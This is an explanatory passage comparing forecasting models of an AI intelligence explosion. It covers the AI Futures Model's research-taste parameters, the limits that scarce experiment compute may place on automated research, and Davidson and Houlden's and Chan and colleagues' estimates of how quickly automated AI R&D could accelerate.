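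The taste slope, the speed at which AI moves up the scale of human researchers, has more influence than any other parameter on the time from an Automated Coder to ASI. The value of a top researcher's taste relative to a median one's also matters, because it and the taste slope together determine m. The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 matters too, because the group sets β by running the model through roughly the past decade, and faster past progress implies a lower β.

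Several other settings affect the length of the takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to ASI, but do not appear in the formula for b. One is how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated. Another is how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research, for which Lifland's 90% range is 2-fold to about 200-fold.

The settings are correlated. Lifland assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its taste probably does too, and some parameters speed up research both before and after coding is automated. Early automation and fast takeoff therefore tend to occur in the same simulations. Of the simulations where AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone in 2027, 35% have a lower b than *AI 2027* did, about twice the share in all simulations. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, a user of the model should lower the odds of a fast takeoff as well as push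 back the date.

### Why the new model is slower than *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast differently. They started from a superhuman coder, a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. At this milestone, the company can run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with no new hardware, and how much AI would speed up that work.

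| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Uplift | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| ASI | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The March 2027 date was an assumption from the scenario, and the 4-year figure excluded the 15% of cases in which the first step takes no time. The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in 13 months. Dividing human time by uplift is valid here because both refer to research at the same level of software, where the remaining ideas are equally hard to find.

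The human-only times are the weak point. Lifland told AXRP that it is hard even to know how to ask about them, and that the estimates rested partly on Kokotajlo's ideas and on his own rough extrapolation to later milestones. For the last step, the 80% range ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The value of r, which governed diminishing returns, came from working backwards from the first human-only time, so a guess about that step influenced the estimates for later ones.

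The new model replaces those guesses with estimates of taste and of how hard ideas are to find. This is an improvement because researchers can test the two separately, though the values are still uncertain. To reproduce a b of 0.7 in the new model, m would have to be about 0.65 with β unchanged, or β about 0.12 with m unchanged. Either would be far from the median settings.

By elimination, the group attributes most of the change to slower improvement in AI's research taste (a lower taste slope). The old model already included an explicit estimate of the gap between top and median researchers, and the group considers the new β fairly favourable to fast progress. But *AI 2027* never stated a taste slope, so nobody can compare the old and new values.

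Comparing only b also makes takeoff in the new model look slower than it is, because the old takeoff model held compute fixed and the new one lets it grow. Only 17% of the new simulations have a b of 0.7 or lower, yet 38% go from a superhuman coder to ASI at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. (The share with a taste-only singularity is also 38%, by coincidence.) Growing compute also makes the slowest takeoffs rarer, so the new model's results are less sharply divided between intelligence explosions and takeoffs that fizzle out.

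### When the test fails

A b above 1 means that taste can't sustain acceleration without help. In the simulations it usually gets help. If X is experiment throughput and C is training compute, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

X × C^m × S^(m−β)

The test isolates the last term, which falls slowly with the median settings. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, and X and C are fixed, the growth rate would be about 13% lower after a year. To keep it level, the other two terms together need to rise by only about 17% a year. Growth in experiment throughput alone could do this. So could training compute, if it grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, because a larger training run produces a model with better taste even when the methods haven't changed.

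If the inputs grow faster than that, progress accelerates even though m is below β. The acceleration lasts only while the inputs keep growing, unlike in a taste-only singularity.

Lifland's results suggest that AI can progress this quickly without a taste-only singularity. In 43% of the simulations, AI goes from an Automated Coder to ASI in under three years, but only 38% have a taste-only singularity. At least 5% of the simulations must therefore reach ASI in under three years without one, and the true share is higher if any runs with a singularity took longer. The median run takes about five years. More coding automation also helps after the Automated Coder arrives, but it helps less as chips for experiments run short. Growing compute seems to matter more, based on what the group calls a shallow investigation.

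The length of the takeoff depends heavily on when the Automated Coder arrives. A reader of the model found that changing the setting for time-horizon doublings from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, although it should have affected only the first stage. The group reran the model and found that the change had delayed the Automated Coder to around 2040, when compute grows more slowly in the model. Delaying it to nearly the same date with a different setting also gave a takeoff of a little over four years.

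The value of b matters most when compute stops growing. If a treaty froze the supply of chips, or investors stopped paying for them, a project with a b of 1.2 would slow down, while one with a b of 0.7 would keep accelerating. If companies keep building data centres at today's pace, whether b is 1.1 or 0.9 makes much less difference to the forecast. Lifland expects the growth of both compute and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s, which is one reason his forecasts have such a long tail.

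### How the forecasters depart from their model

The group treats the model's output as a starting point, not as its forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the results by judgement, and both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

| Automated Coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
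| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

The large change is in the middle row, mostly for reasons that the taste-only test doesn't cover. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips, runs the factories that make them, or automates the rest of the economy. These uses of AI take longer to have an effect than better software, but Lifland thinks they could make a substantial difference within a year. They would help most in the runs where taste alone is too weak. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow for.

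Lifland thinks undiscovered mistakes in the model are more likely to have made takeoff too fast than too slow, but he judges the omissions that make it too slow to be more important. That is a reasonable view, but the step from 43% to 60% is a judgement, and the group has published no calculation for it. He also gives considerable weight to slow outcomes, and told AXRP that his 80th percentile is ten years or perhaps a little more.

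Kokotajlo's median is about a year and a half. He adjusts for much the same reasons, and he questions the link between early automation and fast takeoff. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first method that works may be very inefficient, so better software could improve it extremely quickly. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, and in December he thought arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than new evidence about the parameters. In particular, he wanted to re-examine the condition for a software-only explosion and the research steps that must happen in sequence.

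The third member of the group, who first published forecasts in August 2026, used explicit rules to make the adjustments. To allow for AI that improves hardware, this forecaster limited the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, choosing each simulation's maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, the forecaster also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. The numbers are guesses, but stating them lets critics dispute specific ones.

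The adjustments to the Automated Coder's date went the other way. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his forecast earlier, to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also changed some takeoff settings, which made his takeoff slightly faster. In August, the group clarified that all its forecasts assume progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

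A reader who wants to know how fast a forecaster expects takeoff to be needs the forecast for the interval between milestones, because subtracting one median date from another can mislead. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI at the level of top experts were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The distributions for both dates have long tails of very late outcomes, which push the later median back.

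### The August 2026 taste revisions

The August 2026 revisions to the taste parameters all move the result towards acceleration. Lifland raised both his taste slope and his estimate of a top researcher's taste, which increases m and lowers b. The table gives b for each forecaster's settings, with β kept at 0.315.

| Forecaster | m | b | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
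| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 25 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 16 months |
| Third member | 0.36 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Kokotajlo | 0.38 | 0.89 | 8 months |

Lifland's medians still narrowly fail the test. If his uncertainty about β/m is as wide as it was in December, the revision raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 38% to about 46%. The settings of the other two give a chance between 55% and 60%. None of the three reaches the 0.7 of *AI 2027*.

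These figures hold only if β is unchanged. Each forecaster can choose different values for the settings that determine β, and a β of 0.4 would put all three figures above 1.

Some of the August update pushed towards a faster takeoff, but the group also began to count the time it takes to train a new model before better methods can improve the AI doing the research. That change on its own made takeoff somewhat slower.

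## Allowing for limited computing power for experiments

The taste-only test holds experiment throughput fixed. To forecast what happens after AI takes over coding, a modeller must also decide how far extra labour can raise throughput when there are too few chips to run all the finished code at once.

AI coders also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculations below assume that AI labour uses no compute.

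### The formula and its ceiling

Economists often describe such limits with a constant-elasticity formula. If X is experiment throughput, C is experiment compute and L is labour, each measured relative to its level today, then

X = [α × C^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at today's mix of labour and compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can substitute for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the two are complements, so extra labour adds less and less without extra compute. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, X = C^α × L^(1−α). When ρ is positive, enough labour can replace compute.

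The ceiling follows directly. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves

X = α^(1/ρ) × C

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a case where α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−5), or 32, so infinitely many AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The table shows how throughput approaches the ceiling for several values of ρ, with α at 0.5 and the number of chips fixed.

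| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Davidson argues that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It does matter little for the first tenfold increase, but after a thousandfold increase the two values already give results that differ by a factor of three.

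A feedback loop that relies on adding workers also weakens long before it reaches the ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, the first doubling of labour raises throughput by 40%, but a doubling after a thousandfold increase raises it by only 14%. If labour grows in proportion to software efficiency and β is 0.315, progress accelerates only until labour has grown about 50-fold, when throughput is about five times today's level.

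Davidson keeps α at 0.5 and considers it less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to both. Setting α to compute's share of research spending, about two-thirds by Ho and Whitfill's estimate, lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. An online commenter on this research guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. That implies an α of about 0.3 and a ceiling of nearly 500.

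One of Davidson's readers used a thought experiment to show why the starting point matters. Imagine a company with all of today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks slowly. If its managers set ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, they would conclude that no number of extra researchers could make it more than six times as fast. Real companies with the same chips and thousands of staff are surely much faster than that. The managers should have set α close to zero because labour is so scarce. Anyone using the formula therefore has to judge whether labour or compute is scarcer today.

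### The values in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses a version with diminishing returns to each input:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

The exponent of 0.5 on labour represents the stepping-on-toes effect, so four times as many coders count as twice the labour. The exponent of 0.65 means that ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as much compute.

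Lifland's figure of a roughly 15-fold gain from unlimited coding labour implies an α of about 0.66, close to compute's share of spending in Ho and Whitfill's data. With that value, a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles throughput, and a millionfold increase raises it about fivefold. Ten times as many chips would raise throughput 2.6-fold, which is more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in coding labour. Each doubling of chips also raises the ceiling by 57%.

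The 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2.0 to 201. At the low end, automating all coding would at most double the pace of research, and further progress would have to come mainly from better taste or more chips. At the high end, coding labour alone could drive progress for a long time. The group based its settings on hypothetical questions, such as what a company would achieve with ten times the compute or with infinite labour. These questions are about human researchers, so the answers may not hold for an AI that runs experiments more efficiently than people.

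Other modellers make different choices. METR combines labour and compute with the Cobb-Douglas formula, so its model has no ceiling, although extra labour still has diminishing returns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to better algorithms, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute but warns that a shortage of it could prevent an explosion.

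| Model | Inputs to research | Effect of unlimited labour with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Experiment compute only | None |
| AI Futures Model | Labour and compute, σ ≈ 0.87 | About 15-fold, with a range of 2 to 201 |
| METR | Labour and compute, σ = 1 | No ceiling |
| Tadepalli | Labour, with experiment compute left out | No ceiling from experiments |

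### Why taste escapes the ceiling

The AI Futures Model multiplies throughput by research taste, so a shortage of chips limits throughput without capping research effort. Doubling taste still doubles research effort, even when more coders would not increase throughput.

Instead of multiplying from the outside, a modeller could treat better judgement as saving chips, which would multiply C, or as equivalent to having more workers, which would multiply L. The choice makes a large difference once coding labour is unlimited.

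| What taste multiplies | Effect of tripling taste | b with the median m and β |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput as a whole | 3-fold | 1.21 |
| Experiment compute | 2-fold | 1.94 |
| Labour | None | No acceleration possible |

The right choice depends on what the researcher is doing. Picking an idea that yields twice the improvement, or drawing a more general lesson from a result, makes the whole experiment more valuable. Stopping a hopeless run early or choosing a test that needs less compute frees chips for other work. Foster and colleagues' agents reached the same score in less computing time, which is closer to saving compute. Checking the code more carefully is ordinary labour. Taste as the AI Futures Model defines it mostly affects the value of experiments, but some of it saves compute, so the outside multiplier probably overstates its effect somewhat.

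It is also doubtful that better judgement can always get more out of the same chips. Davidson describes the sceptical view that AI will eventually make experiments as efficient as they can be, but new ideas will keep getting harder to find, so each will need more experiments and progress will slow.

Even a researcher with perfect judgement has to run some tests, if only to confirm that a method works at full size. If these tests take 10% of a company's experiment compute, perfect judgement about everything else could make research at most ten times as fast, unless it also led to better ideas. The model's Superintelligent AI Researcher has about 50 times the taste of a median researcher. If all of that came from avoiding wasted experiments, the unavoidable tests could take no more than 2% of the compute that a median researcher needs. An AI that finds much larger improvements could speed up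 research by more than these tests would otherwise allow, so the case for very high taste depends more on better ideas than on less waste.

The AI researchers Forethought interviewed thought that abundant AI labour could probably learn significantly more from limited compute, for example by running smaller experiments and focusing on improvements that don't need large tests. Overall, they expected progress to be perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty. The AI Futures Model allows a speedup of about 50-fold, which is its 15-fold ceiling for coding multiplied by the 3.4-fold gain from replacing an average human staff with one that has the best researcher's taste. The researchers may have been too cautious, and they were not considering infinite labour, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that the two gains multiply in full.

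### What company spending shows about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how well chips can replace people, from how AI companies responded to changing prices. If the price of chips halves relative to that of staff, a company that minimises its costs will use 1.4 times as many chips per researcher when σ is 0.5 and six times as many when σ is 2.58.

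The data consist of 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and the price of compute from rental rates for chips. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated σ in two ways.

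| Version | What labour combines with | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | All research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Frontier experiments | Research compute divided by training compute | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The raw-compute estimate implies that labour and chips are good substitutes, while the frontier-experiment estimate implies that adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more large experiments. The second estimate of σ is below zero, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

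The versions differ in whether useful experiments have to grow with the company's largest training runs. Suppose a company's research compute and training compute both grow tenfold. In the raw-compute version, it has ten times as much compute for experiments. In the frontier-experiment version, it can run only as many experiments as before, because each one now needs ten times the compute.

That difference reverses what the companies' spending implies. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper good can replace a more expensive one. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. In the frontier-experiment version, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something whose relative price was rising, which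 suggests that they could not do without it.

The result matters because Whitfill and Wu also derive when better software can set off an explosion with chips held fixed. If σ is above 1, λ, the exponent for the stepping-on-toes effect, only has to exceed β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. But their calculation treats all researchers as equally skilled, so it does not rule out an explosion driven by better research taste.

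Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. A commenter calculated that their method puts OpenAI's research compute over two years at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion every year would not affect σ, but an error that changed with prices would.

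The raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed close to zero.

In the online discussion, the pair said they would choose the frontier-experiment version if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate so much. They conceded that this argument is not conclusive, since both versions could be wrong.

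Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps replacing some people with AI agents to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling labour reveals little about a ceiling, though. With α at 0.5, it raises throughput by 39.7% if ρ is −0.2 and by 41.4% if ρ is 0, a difference too small for any manager to guess. Yet throughput has a ceiling of 32 times its starting level in the first case and no ceiling in the second. With a hundred times the labour, throughput would rise sixfold in the first case and tenfold in the second, a difference that a company could hope to detect. AI agents make such a test possible for the first time.

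### Evidence from other industries

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, the argument for a bottleneck relied on estimates from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that a bottleneck of that strength would end a software-only explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100.

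Davidson, writing for Forethought, replies that we can learn little about AI research from these numbers. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This objection is strong, for the same reason that we would learn so little from a survey about doublings, but it makes a high ceiling as uncertain as a low one.

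Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to ρ = 0. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. It may take longer if finding better ways to do research itself requires experiments.

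Estimates from factories also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson expects the bottleneck to limit better workers less than additional ones.

Davidson's case rests partly on intuition. After talking to researchers and considering what abundant labour could do, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. But the two sides disagree about the ceiling itself, and Forethought's interviews gave a range of 2 to 20, most of which is below 10 or not far above it. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue for a low ceiling.

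### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson also replies that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed, because better software lets the same chips train more models of a given ability. Labour and experiments can then both grow, so the bottleneck argument, which depends on one input staying fixed, no longer applies.

If software efficiency multiplies both inputs in full, throughput at most doubles with each doubling of S. Progress would accelerate whenever β is below 1, even if σ is also below 1. But a β fitted to the raw number of chips is already lower because experiments increasingly needed less computing power during the years that supply the data. Adding the benefit again would count most of it twice.

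The remaining question is whether experiments at a fixed level of ability stay useful as the best models improve. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible experiments close to the frontier has fallen over the past decade. If algorithmic progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. But Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. That is hard to reconcile with the frontier-experiment estimate, which implies that research effort hardly grew.

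Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much computing power was used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 methods. Two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used these methods in their main stage of training. Researchers limited to eight H100s, a standard chip for AI data centres, could have developed about half of the methods. A quarter needed almost no computing power because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers could check the results without training a whole model.

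These figures support Davidson, but they leave out failed and unpublished experiments, methods that companies keep secret, and often the later tests at larger sizes. Barnett thinks researchers could have managed with less compute than they used, which would strengthen Davidson's case.

The trend is less encouraging, because among methods that used a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth reflects what new ideas need, a company that fitted five years of progress into one would need about 100 times as much compute per idea by the end of that year. Better software would offset some of the increase. Barnett also found that experiment size and the number of chips rose together, so researchers may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips.

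Davidson's last reply is that a company can change what it works on. The constant-elasticity formula describes a process limited by its scarcest input, but there may be several routes to better AI, and a company needs only one that the shortage of chips doesn't block. It could improve the software that lets a model use tools, produce better training data or rely on small tests. Lifland makes a similar allowance when he adjusts the AI Futures Model's results by judgement. However, ideas may run out sooner on a route that needs few experiments, so the route that is easiest to automate may not improve AI much.

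### Ideas that show their value only at large scale

The sceptics answer that small experiments can give the wrong result. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but work well at large scale. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, but both became important with much larger models. People could think of these methods early, but they had to build large models to find out whether the methods worked.

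In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that some transformative methods look modest in small tests, so researchers may not recognise them before committing a lot of compute. If most efficiency gains come from such methods, limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The transformer is evidence for both sides. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips, so inventing it took little computing power. In Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison, the modern transformer's lead over the older design grew with model size even among very small models, so a careful researcher could have noticed the trend. But that comparison used a transformer with years of further improvements, and nobody could have known from a few small models that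 the trend would continue across many orders of magnitude.

This also weakens Davidson's argument based on the past decade. Measured progress could have stayed fast without more frontier experiments because growing training runs kept increasing the gains from old ideas. Epoch AI points out that models of an explosion may include experiment compute but generally leave out this dependence on training compute. If hardware were fixed, better research taste or more experiments would not by themselves replace those gains.

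AI researchers might get around the problem by finding methods that work well at today's scale, or many small improvements that work at any scale. Epoch AI thinks this is probably hard, because people would otherwise have found such methods already. But people's failure to find them is weaker evidence that researchers far better than any human would also fail. Better training data is more promising because its benefits may depend less on scale.

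Davidson and Epoch AI emphasise opposite sides of the argument, but their forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance of software progress on that scale in a year.

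## Comparing models that count better AI as more researchers

The AI Futures Model has a separate quantity for research taste. Most other modellers convert every improvement in AI, including better judgement, into an equivalent number of extra researchers, then test whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. This lets them use historical estimates of r, most of which come from counting people. But it also requires a figure for how many extra researchers are equivalent to a given improvement in researcher quality, and the result can depend heavily on that figure.

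### Three settings and a simulation

The fullest version of this approach is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson and Houlden start when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They assume that the company gets no more chips after that, and that its research labour grows in proportion to the quality of its software.

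Three settings largely determine what happens next, and each simulation draws them at random from these ranges.

| Setting | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because chips are scarce and researchers duplicate each other's work. In a simple formula where labour and compute matter equally, having 30 times as many workers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

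After the jump, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p, about 0.3, is the number of times progress doubles when the number of parallel workers doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. If r is 3.6, it takes 14% less, and if r is 0.4, it takes 37% more. The simulations also lower r steadily as software approaches its limits.

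Davidson and Houlden report how many years of AI progress the company makes in one year or in four months. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. The last column of the next table shows the chances if progress stayed at its initial faster pace and had no limits.

| Outcome | Simulated chance | Chance if the initial pace held |
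|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same as the chance that the initial speed-up is above 6 or above 20. The 57% therefore depends mainly on the estimate of the initial speed-up, which is a judgement based on surveys and a simple formula. The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts of progress. Without it, ten years of progress in four months would be impossible even with the largest initial speed-up.

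Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI contributes increasingly to research over five years before automating all of it. This raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. This version also starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, and uses a median r of 1.7. Davidson and Houlden think these more favourable settings probably explain the increase.

### What a better researcher is worth in workers

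In this model, software doubles when an improvement speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Halving the compute needed to run each copy counts as one doubling, because the same chips can then run twice as many copies. Gains in the AI's capability are harder to convert, because the modeler has to decide how many extra copies they are worth.

Davidson and Houlden estimated that when a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a more capable model, the effect is equivalent to about 2 doublings of its workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

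The AI Futures Project calls parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". It prefers to estimate taste directly, but accepts that giving credit for better ability brings Davidson and Houlden's method closer to its own.

The intuition behind the objection is that one brilliant researcher may be able to do what no number of average researchers could. If so, it is hard to say what it means for a highly capable AI to be worth a million workers.

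Davidson replied to a reader's version of this objection by converting ability into numbers of workers in small steps. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation better than average speeds up progress 1.5-fold, and tripling the number of average researchers would do the same. Then one standard deviation of ability is equivalent to tripling the workforce. If every further standard deviation also speeds up progress 1.5-fold, a genius who makes progress ten times as fast counts as about 500 average workers. Davidson agrees that 500 average people might never match the genius. But the model also assumes that extra workers keep helping without limit, which is just as unrealistic, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

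This is a good defence of the arithmetic. The workers are only a unit of measurement, and the conversion works as long as each further standard deviation speeds up research by the same factor. The AI Futures Model relies on nearly the same assumption when it extends its lognormal scale of taste beyond the human range, so changing the unit does not avoid the problem.

The exchange rate is a more serious weakness because it may change as the workforce grows. A company that already runs millions of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips gains little from doubling the number of researchers. A better researcher would then be worth more extra copies than it is today, so an exchange rate based on today's companies would undervalue ability. Davidson acknowledges that returns to extra copies may fall more steeply during an explosion.

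The choice of rate also determines whether the median simulation speeds up at all. The next table changes only the rate and keeps Davidson and Houlden's other median settings.

| Evidence for the rate | Doublings of workers per doubling of training efficiency | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI company researchers | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Small machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 1.2 |
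| Studies of human productivity | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The survey row uses Davidson's corrected figure of a 2.2-fold productivity gain from ten times the effective compute. This is probably too low, because it relies on an estimate by Greenblatt in which some of the extra compute goes to running more and faster copies. Even so, the evidence is consistent with an exchange rate either above or below the threshold.

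Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from lower running costs alone, to check whether their conclusion depended on how they valued better ability. They got a value between 1 and 2 and concluded that acceleration was still fairly likely. But this estimate omits the reductions for fixed experiment compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns that lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.2. If the same reductions apply, r is only 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration in their model therefore depends on the value they assign to better ability.

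Davidson and Houlden's settings can also be compared with the AI Futures Model's by expressing both in terms of effective compute. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers 4 times as productive and the next improvement about 3.2 times as hard to find. With the AI Futures Project's December 2025 medians, researchers become 1.8 times as productive and the next improvement 2.1 times as hard to find. The productivity figures differ partly because the 4 includes every benefit of a more capable AI, while the 1.8 includes only better research taste.

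### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a simpler calculation to estimate how soon after full automation progress would become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. AI models generate about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. If future AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million people. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

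They then assume that this workforce grows in proportion to software quality, whether the software becomes cheaper to run or more capable. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The underlying values average 1.40 for λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, and 1.01 for β, the difficulty exponent. The rest of the calculation follows from the difference, 0.39:

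- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.
- The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result holds only if AI does all the research, r stays at these levels, and no shortage of compute, data or time slows the work.

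The calculation is cautious in that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, so the sudden arrival of 20 million researchers has no immediate effect. By contrast, Davidson and Houlden's median simulation begins with progress already eight times as fast as today.

But a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers raises their output 2.6-fold, even though people working in parallel normally duplicate some of each other's work. Past data constrain the ratio of λ to β much better than either value alone. With the same ratio, reaching the tenfold pace takes about two years if λ is 1 and about three with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6. Knowing r is therefore not enough to predict how quickly progress would accelerate, even when r is clearly above 1.

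The assumption about compute matters even more. If Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction for fixed compute is right, all three values of r fall below 1, and progress slows instead. Even without that reduction, two of the three 90% intervals for r include values below 1.

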